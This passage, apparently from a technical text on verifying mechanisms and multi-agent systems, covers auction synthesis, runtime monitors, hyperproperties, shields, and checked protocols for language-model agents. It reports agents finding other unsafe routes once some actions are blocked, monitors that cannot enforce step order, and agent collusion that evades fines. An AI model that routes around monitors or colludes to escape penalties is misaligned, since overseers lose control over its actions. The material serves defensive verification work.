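The example with a fixed set of actions is a Japanese auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. Bidders can only "accept" or "decline". Eight rules define how the auction works. For example, the price starts at 0 and rises by a fixed step until the item sells or the price reaches its limit, a bidder wins when she is the only active one, and the winner pays the current price. A ninth rule requires every combination of types to have a Nash equilibrium in which nobody makes a loss and the item goes to the bidder who values it most. Mittelmann and colleagues prove that a mechanism with the full value of 1 exists, so their algorithm would return one.

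The turn-based example is an English auction in which two bidders take turns outbidding each other. The specification requires the highest total value in an equilibrium. One of the printed rules uses "and" where it needs "if … then", so it requires both bidders to win at once. The rule was presumably meant to end the auction when somebody bids the maximum. Given the rules as printed, a synthesis program would find no mechanism that satisfies them all, and the designer would have to work out whether the requirements really conflict or one of them contains a mistake.

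Synthesis for both examples can take triply exponential time, or doubly exponential time without the requirement about equilibria. The triply exponential expression 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) equals 16 for n = 1 and has 78 digits for n = 3. Mittelmann and colleagues point out that these upper limits depend only on the length of the formula, and that formulas are usually short. But the requirement about equilibria lengthens the formula, because it has a separate part for each combination of types. Mittelmann and colleagues assume that no two bidders have the same type, which leaves six combinations for two bidders and three types, and more than 3.6 million for ten bidders and ten types.

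The paper reports no runs of the algorithm, so these auctions are evidence only that it would work in principle. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice*, combine this work with their earlier results on checking, but the solvable cases are still the same two. The method covers only deterministic mechanisms because the logic has no probabilities, as Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2023) note in *Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms with Strategy Logic*.

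### Gaps that a search can find

A common objection to synthesis is that the program may satisfy the formulas in an unintended way, as with the bridge that nobody may cross. The nine rules for the Japanese auction allow this because they state what happens when only one bidder is active but don't connect being active with accepting or declining.

Suppose there are two bidders, the price step is 1/3, and the types are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The following mechanism satisfies all nine rules:

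- If exactly one bidder accepts in the first round, she gets the painting for 1/3.
- If both accept or both decline, their later actions have no effect. The price rises to 1 and the painting remains unsold.

Suppose the painting is worth 1/3 to Ann and 1 to Ben. If Ben accepts and Ann declines, he gains 2/3 and she gains nothing. Neither can do better by switching alone, because either switch would prevent the sale. This is an equilibrium without losses, and the painting goes to the person who values it more. The same holds for every other pair of different types, so the mechanism has the full value of 1.

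This mechanism is nearly useless as an auction. Ann and Ben have to know in advance who values the painting more, and if the designer could count on that, there would be little need for an auction. If both hope to win, neither gets the painting. The specification permits this because it requires only one good equilibrium for each combination of types and lets the strategies differ between combinations. A human designer given the same specification would build an ordinary Japanese auction without noticing that it allows anything else. A specification for synthesis therefore has to be more complete than one for checking rules that a person wrote.

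The designer can close this gap by requiring that, as long as the painting is unsold, every active bidder can remain active and can also leave, whatever the other does. After a clash in the mechanism above, neither bidder can leave, so the program would have to reject that mechanism. In practice, designers would treat each synthesised mechanism as a draft. They would test it against properties outside the specification, look at sample executions and add any missing requirements before synthesising again. Each addition can make the specification unsatisfiable, so designers may have to choose between requirements.

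#### Rules that people can follow

Synthesised rules may also be correct but incomprehensible. A table with thousands of positions could satisfy every formula and leave bidders unable to tell what to do. Machine-checked proofs like those *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* proposes help with part of this problem. A proof that honesty is best gives a bidder a simple strategy, though it won't help her explain why she lost. Mittelmann argues that rigorous analysis can improve trust in machine-created mechanisms.

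Another approach is to limit what the program may build. A designer can ask for the mechanism with the fewest positions. If the actions and values are fixed, limiting the number of positions also makes the problem solvable in principle, because only finitely many candidates remain. Even so, with ten positions and two participants who have two actions each, there are 10⁴⁰ ways to define the moves alone.

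The building blocks can also be familiar. *Logic-Based Synthesis of Fair Voting Rules Using Composable Modules* (2019) takes this approach to elections, where no rule is fair in every respect and attempts to trade off the desired properties often lead to inconsistencies. Officials who already understand the modules have a better chance of understanding the resulting voting rule.

The designer can also require that participants be able to play well by following a short list of condition-action rules. Mittelmann reports that checking a given mechanism against strategies of this kind is PSPACE-complete, and she and her colleagues have applied the method to repeated auctions for advertising keywords. These results concern checking, so for now a designer would use them to filter drafts after synthesis. The filter would be useful even for the faulty Japanese auction, where a bidder only chooses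 between "accept" and "decline", because no short rule that mentions only her own value determines which she should choose.

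## What monitoring a running system can establish

Once a mechanism is running, a runtime monitor can examine its real executions without a model of the participants. State explosion doesn't affect the monitor, because it reads only the current execution. If monitors could establish everything that a design-time check does, designers could skip most of the work described so far.

### What a monitor can block

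In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by inspecting each step a system is about to take and stopping the system if the step would break the rule. Firewalls and operating system file access controls work this way.

One of his examples is a seller whose customers pay in advance. The monitor is an automaton with two nodes, "nothing owed" and "customer has paid". A payment leads from the first to the second, and the only move out of the second is to serve that customer. If the seller tries to do anything else after taking the money, the automaton has no matching move and the monitor stops the seller's program.

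This doesn't get the customer served. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing never attempts a forbidden step. "Every customer who pays eventually gets served" is a liveness property, and Schneider shows that no monitor of this kind can enforce one. He derives three conditions that an enforceable rule has to meet:

- It judges each execution on its own, because the monitor has only one.
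- If the steps so far violate it, nothing that happens later can put that right. The system might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope of a later repair.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps.

Together these conditions describe safety properties. A monitor that only reports violations has the same difficulty with liveness, because even if the log shows that the seller hasn't served Ann for a year, the seller could still serve her tomorrow. Operators therefore set deadlines. "Every customer who pays gets served within 24 hours" is a safety property, so a violation can be detected from the log.

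Even so, no monitor can enforce the deadline, because it can stop the seller's program but can't stop time from passing. If the deadline counted program steps instead of hours, a monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the deadline. That would satisfy the rule, but Ann still wouldn't get the service she paid for. A more powerful monitor could hold Ann's payment and release it only when the seller delivers, so that a payment without service never takes effect.

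All this assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step and that the monitored program can't tamper with it. Schneider points out that a system may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others hidden deep inside it. If someone can hand over the painting through an administrator's page without creating a log entry, the log will show no violation there even when one occurs.

### Properties that compare executions

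Strategy-proofness is a statement about what would have happened if a bidder had bid something else, and the log of an auction doesn't contain that. Consider two auctions in which Ann and Ben bid 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and Ann wins ties:

- Auction A charges the winner the other bid.
- Auction B does the same, except that a winner who bid 2/3 pays nothing.

Suppose the painting is worth 1 to Ann and 1/3 to Ben, and both bid honestly. Ann wins and pays 1/3 in both auctions, so the two logs are identical. But only A is strategy-proof. If Ann had bid 2/3 in auction B, she would still have won, but she would have paid nothing and gained 1 instead of 2/3. A monitor that uses only the log must return the same result for both auctions, so it is wrong about one of them. Recording more rounds of the same bids doesn't help, because the logs would still match.

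The auctions differ for only three of the 16 possible pairs of bids, those in which the winner bids 2/3 and the other bid is above zero. Once such a pair occurs, a monitor that compares each payment with the second-highest bid will raise an alarm in auction B. This check is useful, but it tests only whether the winner pays the other bid. Someone still has to prove that this pricing rule makes honest bidding the best strategy.

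*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of executions, and a system satisfies it if all its executions belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so whether a system satisfies it can depend on how the system's executions relate to one another. An example is the requirement that the average response time over all executions be below one second. No single slow execution violates this requirement, since the others may be fast enough to keep the average below one second.

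Secrecy is another hyperproperty. Ben's sealed bid is secret if Ann would have observed the same things had he bid differently. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the policy "the possible outputs don't depend on the secret". A second program violates the policy because it always outputs the secret bit. Yet every execution of the second program is also a possible execution of the first, so there is no single step that a monitor could block. Somebody who knew the secrets could notice the pattern by comparing many runs, but not from any single log.

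Some hyperproperties are easier to handle because a fixed number of finite executions is enough to refute them. For strategy-proofness in a one-round auction without randomness, two are enough. In auction B, Ann bids 1 in one execution and 2/3 in the other, while her value and Ben's bid stay the same. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who can reset the system and run it again, which would allow this kind of comparison. A tester can do that before deployment, but the operator of a live auction can't, because the painting has been sold and Ben may bid something else next time.

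A model checker can compare two executions by running two copies of the system side by side. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k executions are always enough to refute a safety hyperproperty, checking it amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system. For the auctions, the two copies differ only in Ann's bid, as in the HOARe² proof, and a state is bad if she gains more from the false bid than from the honest one. Together with the same check for Ben, this gives the 96 comparisons from the sealed-bid example. The false bid is better in none of them in auction A and in six in auction B.

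Logics and tools exist for this kind of check. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) extend LTL with quantifiers over several executions, so a formula can compare them. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider uses copies of a system to check hyperproperties with tools engineers already apply to industrial designs.

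### How long a clean record has to be

For safety properties, an operator might hope that a long period without violations is as good as a proof. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, the operator needs a period so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it:

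e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

A single unit would have to run for about 342,000 years. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years, with no failures and no changes to the software.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA about systems such as aircraft controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They take a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one unit until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. They assume that every input is equally likely to cause a failure, that the tester treats the software as a black box, and that the test reproduces real operating conditions.

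There are two possible shortcuts to establishing a system's reliability. One is to fix errors as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first and the sixth repair. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last error would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. In theory, this works if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions, simultaneous failures were much more common than they would have been if the failures were independent. Confirming independence at the required level would take as long as testing the system itself.

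Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. They set this case aside because such systems usually don't count as real-time systems, but a monthly auction is a good example of one. Most mechanisms also need far less reliability than aircraft do. Ten units have to run for about four months to show fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all such cases.

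Assuming a constant failure rate is a bigger problem for mechanisms than the number of hours, because participants can profit from failures and so look for them. In auction B, winning bids of 2/3 may be rare for years, but once Ann discovers that they are free, she will bid 2/3 whenever she expects it to win. A clean record from before her discovery is therefore weak evidence of how often the auction will fail afterward.

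None of this proves that formal verification does better. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that experiments can't compare it with other methods at such low failure rates, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or reasoning.

### What only observation can find

A log comes from the real system, with its actual compiler, network and users, while a proof applies to a model of that system. When Garg and colleagues compared a stock exchange's results with those of their verified algorithm, they found unexplained trades in three stocks. The proof about the algorithm couldn't have revealed those trades.

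Observation also reveals false assumptions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an AI agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, processing real cases without affecting them. According to the paper, the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list before a simulation flagged the cause, a rule that dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. A model that represented only whether each customer's name was on the list would have passed every check.

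Many assumptions are safety properties that a monitor can check. The two vans that cross the bridge in odd and even rounds are safe as long as their clocks agree, so a monitor can compare the clocks before each round and stop both vans if the clocks differ. If the model of an online vote assumes one account per person, a monitor can flag accounts that share a telephone number. A careful cheat can evade this check, but the model left out people with more than one account entirely.

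Finally, people who read logs notice things that nobody thought to specify. A seller who sees paintings sell for nothing will ask for a minimum price, even though the system satisfied every formula in its specification. If the same three firms win a city's contracts in strict rotation, an official may suspect a cartel. The log doesn't prove there is one, but the official can use it to decide which firms and contracts to investigate.

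### Shields

Tuan and Sanyal object that monitoring after deployment intervenes only once the harm has occurred. That is true of monitors that only report violations, but a monitor that blocks steps can act earlier. Even then, waiting to block the step that breaks the rule is sometimes too late. Suppose Ann's purchasing program has 10 euros in an account, the bank will deduct a fee of 4 euros in the evening, and the balance must never fall below zero. If the program spends 7 euros, the balance is 3, which is still allowed. The bank's fee then brings the balance to −1, and no monitor on Ann's side can stop the deduction.

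A shield is a monitor that blocks actions early enough to keep the system out of such traps. Designers can compute one before deployment with the backward search that model checkers use for safety properties. In this example, the search starts with the negative balances as the set of states to avoid. It works backward only through moves that the shield can't block, such as the bank's deduction, and so adds all balances below 4 before the fee. At run time, the shield blocks any action that leads into this set, so it blocks the purchase for 7 but allows one for 6.

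A model checker can verify the result by letting the purchasing program request any amount at any time. In whole euros, there are only 22 combinations of a balance from 0 to 10 and a fee that is paid or unpaid. The model doesn't include the program, so the guarantee holds even if a language model makes the requests. This answers another of Tuan and Sanyal's objections, that model checking assumes well-defined transition functions, which language-model agents lack. The account and the shield have such functions, which is enough to verify this property. However, if the bank raises its fee to 5, the shield will let the program spend too much.

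A shield can also keep an agent safe while making it much less useful, for example by refusing every purchase. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. That is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low. The study blocked actions individually, so a shield that looks further ahead might do better, but only if its model includes those other routes.

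### A verified detector for agents that share data

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, combines monitoring with proof for groups of language-model agents that share data. Such an agent may take seconds or minutes between reading and writing, and the data can change in the meantime. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight reservation. While it is drafting, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent books the 14th. Khan calls this stale generation and defines three other faults:

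- An agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the agent calls it.
- An agent relies on a result that another agent has since withdrawn.
- Effects on the outside world, such as two emails, happen in a different order from the one the agent intended.

Khan wrote each fault as a formula in TLA+, and TLC produced an example execution for each. He then wrote detectors and used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that they report a fault exactly when the log satisfies the formula. An ordinary log doesn't record which operations relied on which, so the detector for withdrawn results tests a broader formula than the original and also flags some harmless logs.

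The development consists of 274 machine-checked proof obligations. It still relies on Verus and its standard library, two axioms about how the proofs represent names and missing values, and the assumption that Rust's locks work as intended.

Khan ran three tasks with GPT-4o agents under different kinds of protection, 100 sessions for each combination. The table shows how many sessions contained stale generation:

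| Protection | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Sort support tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Lock data before reading | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Check for changes before writing | 0% | 0% | 3% |

These figures don't show how common the fault is in practice, because Khan designed the tasks to provoke or avoid it. In the first task, both agents have to read the document before either writes. The 3% refers to cases the detector found in which an agent read a ticket that was then outdated and passed on its conclusion without writing anything, which never triggers the check. Khan proved that a stricter version, which also checks such steps, rules out stale generation. The running software accepts or rejects writes using the same function he verified.

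Locking raised the cost of a session by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking before writing increased token use by about 8% in one task. When many agents compete for the same data, each rejected write adds roughly one repeated generation. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and both models are now old. The rates and costs may differ with newer models, but the proofs about the detectors don't depend on the model.

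The detectors also have the limit that the two auctions illustrate. They establish that an agent used outdated data in this execution, but not whether it would have decided differently with current data. Khan had to rerun the agents with the new value to find out. The share of decisions that changed ranged from none to all, depending on the agent's role.

### Dividing the work

These results support using both methods, with different tasks for each. Designers prove the claims that no log can settle, and they prove them from conditions that a log can refute. The monitor then watches those conditions. *TraceFix*, for example, adds a runtime monitor to its checked protocols. For Ann and Ben's second-price auction, the division could look like this:

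| Claim | Before deployment | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| The winner pays the other bid | check the program for all bids | compare every payment with the logged bids |
| Honesty is best | prove it from the pricing rule | no direct check possible |
| Every auction ends | prove it, assuming the server keeps running | raise an alarm after a deadline |
| Bids stay secret until the close | compare pairs of executions | record who opens the bid file |
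| Each bidder is a different person | state it as an assumption | look for shared payment details |

The designer also has to decide what happens after an alarm. Suppose the monitor cancels any auction in which two accounts share payment details. If Ann expects to lose, she can register a second account with her own card and get the auction cancelled. The response to an alarm is another rule of the mechanism that participants can exploit, so it belongs in the model that the designer checks before deployment.

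## Protocols for AI agents

The shield for Ann's purchasing program needed no model of the program, because it allowed for every amount the program might request. Designers can check a protocol between language models in the same way. Nobody can describe how a language model produces its next message in a form that a checker could search. But if the protocol limits the language model to a short list of actions at each point, the checker can consider every action on the list, and the protocol has to be safe for all of them.

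Suppose three AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the actions) produce a report. The writer asks the analyst for figures, drafts the report and sends it to the reviewer, who either accepts it or asks for a revision. To revise the report, the writer must ask the analyst for new figures, but the analyst stops after answering one request.

In a system with an analyst, a writer and a reviewer agent, all three finish if the reviewer accepts the first draft. If the reviewer requests a revision, the writer waits for the analyst, which has already stopped, and the reviewer waits for the writer. A checker follows both branches, so it finds this deadlock however rarely the reviewer requests revisions. If the reviewer does so in one run out of 100, a team that tests the system 50 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the deadlock (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The checker's result still holds if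 the team replaces the language model, because the protocol allows the same branches.

The method has two drawbacks. First, the surrounding software must turn whatever the language model writes into one of the permitted messages. A reviewer may reply with a paragraph that neither accepts nor rejects the draft, so the protocol needs a branch for unusable answers. Second, liveness properties become hard to satisfy. A reviewer that can choose freely may ask for revisions forever, which violates the property "the report eventually gets finished". If the designer lets a person decide after the third revision, the property holds as long as everyone keeps acting.

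A successful check proves that the agents coordinate, for example that no agent waits for a message that can't come and that two agents never edit the same file at once. It doesn't prove that the figures are correct or that the report is good, because a reviewer can follow the protocol while accepting every draft unread.

### From a task description to a running system

*TraceFix*, which appeared at a conference in May 2026, automates the design of such protocols. The process has six steps:

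1. A language model reads a task description in ordinary English. It lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them, with the message labels that each channel may carry. A program rejects lists that contradict themselves, for instance by mentioning an undeclared agent.
2. The language model writes a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that translates automatically into TLA+. Wherever an agent has a decision to make, the program contains an "either … or".
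3. The checker TLC searches every order of events and every branch.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the agents' programs, and TLC runs again.
5. Once TLC finds no violation, each agent's program goes word for word into the instructions for the language model that will play that agent, along with the channels and locks it may use.
6. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any operation that uses a channel, lock or label outside the agent's list.

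TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time, that no deadlock occurs, that no agent finishes while holding a lock, and that no messages are left over at the end. By default, a channel can hold up to three messages. If a protocol can exceed that limit, TLC reports a violation instead of silently skipping those executions.

In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper, using six locks and 17 channels. The first protocol had the same fault as the small example above: the analyst handled each researcher's initial request and then stopped. TLC returned a 97-step counterexample in which the reviewer sends back one researcher's section and the researcher asks for new figures that never come, leaving the reviewer waiting for the researcher and the editor waiting for the reviewer. The repair made the analyst accept requests in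 any order and keep working until every researcher was done. A second repair removed a similar fault from the reviewer's program. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

The researchers tested the process on 48 tasks they devised, set in places such as a kitchen, a drug laboratory and a chip factory, with Claude Opus 4.6 designing the protocols. All 48 protocols eventually passed. Thirty (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 for easy tasks but only four of the 16 for hard ones. None needed more than four repairs. Every final check took less than 60 seconds, and designing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

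Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. The nine tasks that involved only locks all passed immediately, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a well-known solution. Messages caused more trouble. In seven cases, an agent committed to waiting for one message before it knew which would arrive. For example, a writer might wait for "accept" when the reviewer has already sent "revise". The language model had used "either … or", which represents the agent's own choice, for a choice that another agent makes. The repair lets the agent wait for either message and branch on the one that arrives.

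Five other repair attempts followed searches that took too long. These searches gave the language model no counterexample to work from, and the remedy was to lower the message limit or simplify how agents retry failed steps. The result applies only to the simplified protocol, which may leave out behaviour that the task needs. When the researchers later reran five of the hard tasks, one about a factory with shared machines didn't finish within five minutes even at the default limit, so its earlier success probably depended on a lower limit or a simpler model. The other four passed with limits of three, five and seven messages.

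### Why verified protocols still fail

The researchers then ran the agents in simulations, some with deliberate tool failures. They compared four arrangements, each in 432 runs with the small language model GPT-5 mini. In a livelock, the agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
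| Verified protocol in the instructions, with the monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Same instructions, without the monitor's check of channels and locks | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A central program handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model checking, because the chat room lacks locks and channels as well as a verified protocol. To isolate it, the researchers kept the monitor and, for 15 tasks, compared a protocol that had failed TLC's check with one that had passed. Across 270 runs in total, deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and the average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when tools failed and agents had to retry, and less clear for tasks where the original problem had been a slow search.

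One of the failed protocols let a software developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let a testing agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of its nine runs ended in deadlock, so a team relying on those runs would have missed the fault. However, with two deliberate tool failures per run, the protocol met 70.8% of its objectives, while the repaired version met all of them.

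The remaining failures occur because the monitor enforces which channels and locks an agent may use, but not the order of its steps. Suppose AI agents make Ann's and Ben's payments between the two accounts, and their instructions tell them to take lock 1 first. If Ben's agent takes lock 2 first, the monitor doesn't block this, because the agent is allowed to use that lock. The deadlock that the protocol was supposed to exclude is then possible again. TLC checked the protocol with the steps in the instructed order, but only the instructions maintain that order, and a language model may not follow them.

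The check did not cover two other kinds of failure. The first is livelock, which TLC didn't look for because the researchers consider some endless loops legitimate, such as a reviewer who keeps rejecting. The second is an agent stopping halfway while holding a lock, which a protocol covers only if its author includes stopping as a branch.

A stricter monitor, which the researchers propose as a small extension, could track each agent's place in its verified program and allow only the next permitted step. The central program had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, but it met all objectives in fewer than half its runs because it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. This suggests that a monitor that enforced the order of steps could have the same weakness unless the protocol had a branch for every such failure.

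Enforcement mattered more with a weaker language model. When the researchers switched to GPT-5 nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points in the two arrangements with enforcement and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. The monitor's rejections rose from 1,354 to 2,350. All these figures come from simulations that the method's developers designed, so they may not carry over to other tasks or newer language models.

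### Thirty requirements for larger systems

The four properties that TLC checks apply to almost any protocol, but larger systems need others as well. Many of these systems now combine Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, with Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents delegate work to one another. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes systems that use both, in which a "host agent" divides a user's request into sub-tasks and passes these to other agents or tools.

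The catalogue contains 16 temporal logic properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a sub-task. Among them are:

- AG (request → AF response): every request eventually gets a response.
- AG (invoke(x) → validated(x)): the host uses an agent or tool only after it has passed validation.
- A sub-task starts only after every sub-task it depends on has been completed.
- The host responds to the user only after it has started every sub-task.
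- A sub-task that ends in a permanent error stays in that state.

Each of these properties looks reasonable, but no system can satisfy them all if an agent that others depend on can fail permanently and the host can't replace its plan. In an example from Allegrini and colleagues, a user wants to invest $1,000. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment. If the data agent fails permanently, the risk calculation is never allowed to start, because it depends on that data. The host is not allowed to respond until it has started every sub-task, so the user never learns of the failure, even though every request must get a response. A designer would have to let the host report a failure before it has started every sub-task.

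Other properties are weaker than they look. The rule about responses requires only that the host has *started* every sub-task, so it would permit an answer before any sub-task has returned a result. The rule about validation doesn't prevent a problem that Allegrini and colleagues themselves describe, in which an agent without access to a bank account asks an agent with access to make a payment. The second agent may have passed validation. To catch this, the model has to record which agent originally requested each action, and the specification has to require that this agent had permission.

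The properties also assume that validation works correctly. If the validation step accepts a malicious agent, the formula is still satisfied even though the system is unsafe. Several liveness properties conflict with treating the language model as free to choose its actions. One requires the host to eventually clarify what the user wants, but a language model could keep asking questions forever. Limiting the number of questions would fix this.

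Allegrini and colleagues wrote down the properties but did not run a checker on an actual system. They leave deriving models from program code and checking those models to future work. The catalogue is therefore most useful as a list of questions for a designer, who has to adapt the formulas before relying on them.

### Getting the specification right

Formal verification requires translating English requests into formulas, and language models are an obvious candidate for the job. The survey by Dantas and colleagues identifies this step as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Language models usually produce formulas with valid syntax, so a checker will accept a mistranslated formula and return a result about the wrong requirement.

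*TraceFix* avoids part of this problem by checking the same four properties for every task, but the language model still lists the locks. Suppose two agents in a task description update the same budget, and the language model doesn't list a lock for it. TLC then has no lock to check, and all four properties hold even though the agents overwrite each other's figures. The benchmark tasks specify the shared resources, so this omission is less likely there than in everyday use. A person can reduce the risk by reviewing the list of agents, locks, counters and channels. The list had at most 33 entries in the benchmark, so it is much easier to read than the programs.

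An agent can be safe by refusing every task, so Dantas and colleagues use the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without violating the safety property. An agent that refuses everything scores 0. Unlike a check of coordination, this measure includes the quality of the work, but it requires someone who can judge whether the work is correct.

### Agents that bargain

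The agents in the simulations so far shared a goal. Agents using A2A may also represent a buyer and a seller, and the standard has no rules about whether their deal is efficient or whether either can gain by misleading the other. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds such rules. It describes a bargaining procedure and an auction as lists of permitted messages with conditions, for example that bids stay hidden until the auction closes. A program between the agents checks each message and sends back any that break the rules.

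In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400. If they split both goods equally, it is only 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum in successful negotiations, with 30 trials per condition:

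| Language model | Free conversation | Fixed procedure | Fixed procedure with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

Without rules, both language models did about as well as agents that split everything equally. The procedure helped Llama 4 Scout noticeably, but checking the messages did not raise its average further. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made the results more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points for the smaller model, but only from 6.6 to 5.8 for the larger one, a drop that could easily be chance with 30 trials.

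The auction used the second-price rule, with three bidders who valued the item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 trials with each language model. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 did so only once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

This is consistent with the theorem that honesty is best in a second-price auction, because the theorem covers what a bidder can gain, not what it will do. The item is worth 90 to the bidder. Against a rival who bids 65, bids of 75, 90 and 100 all win at a price of 65, so the false bids did no harm. Against a rival who bids 80, a bid of 75 would lose the item. Against a rival who bids 95, a bid of 100 would win it at a loss of 5. An operator who checked only whether the right bidder won would see no difference between the two language models until such a rival appeared.

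Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a company could change how its negotiating agents behave just by switching to another language model, and they see the checking program as a safeguard. But in a real auction the program can check only the messages, and a bid of 75 looks the same whether the item is worth 75 or 90 to the bidder. A better safeguard is to test the agent with known item values before deployment and after every change of language model.

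The evidence is limited to two fairly small language models from the same family. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves, and they succeeded in only one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that a faulty set-up and an overly hard task both contributed to the failures.

### Can an institution be verified once for any number of agents?

If nobody can predict how language models will behave, designers can try to make misbehaviour unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a public "governance graph", in which each agent has a status such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Observed violations worsen an agent's status, and good behaviour restores it.

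They argue that such a graph makes safety much easier to verify. Checking the agents means examining each one and every pair, since two agents that are harmless alone may be harmful together, and 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. The graph stays the same however many agents join, so a designer has to verify it only once. After that, only the monitoring work grows, in proportion to the number of agents.

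Part of this argument is sound. A designer can check once that the statuses cover all relevant cases and that each kind of violation triggers the intended change, provided each trigger depends on only one agent's conduct. But Pierucci and colleagues also require the penalty to exceed what an agent gains by breaking the rules. That gain isn't part of the graph and can depend on the number of agents.

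Suppose agents queue for a shared computer, each round of waiting costs 1, and the fine for jumping to the front is 5. With five agents, the last one saves only 4 by jumping, which is less than the fine, so the rule passes the check. With ten agents, the last one saves 9 and gains 4 after the fine, so the rule fails, although the graph is the same. A fine of 2 for every place gained would work for any number of agents, because it is always twice what the agent saves. A designer can prove that once, but the proof has to cover the agents' gains as well as the graph.

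As with the fine at the bridge, though, a fine of twice the gain deters an agent only if the monitor catches more than half of all violations. A monitor that can inspect only a fixed number of actions per hour catches a smaller share as more agents join. Once that share drops below half, the fine no longer deters agents from jumping the queue.

The published proof doesn't cover two agents that depart from the desired behaviour together. This is a more serious gap, because collusion is one of the main dangers the proposal is meant to address. The proof subtracts a fine S from the payoff of any agent that departs. If S is larger than the most that any agent can gain by departing alone, no agent gains by doing so, and the desired behaviour is a Nash equilibrium.

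Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents each sell at a normal or a high price. If both charge the normal price, each earns 10. If only one charges the high price, it loses customers and earns 6, while the other earns 12. If both charge the high price, each earns 18. A rule then fines each agent 5 for charging the high price. An agent that raises its price alone now earns 1 instead of 10, so the rule passes the test in the proof. But if both raise their prices, each keeps 13 after the fine, and an agent that returned to the normal price alone would earn only 12. The cartel is therefore a second Nash equilibrium, and both sellers earn more in it than in the first.

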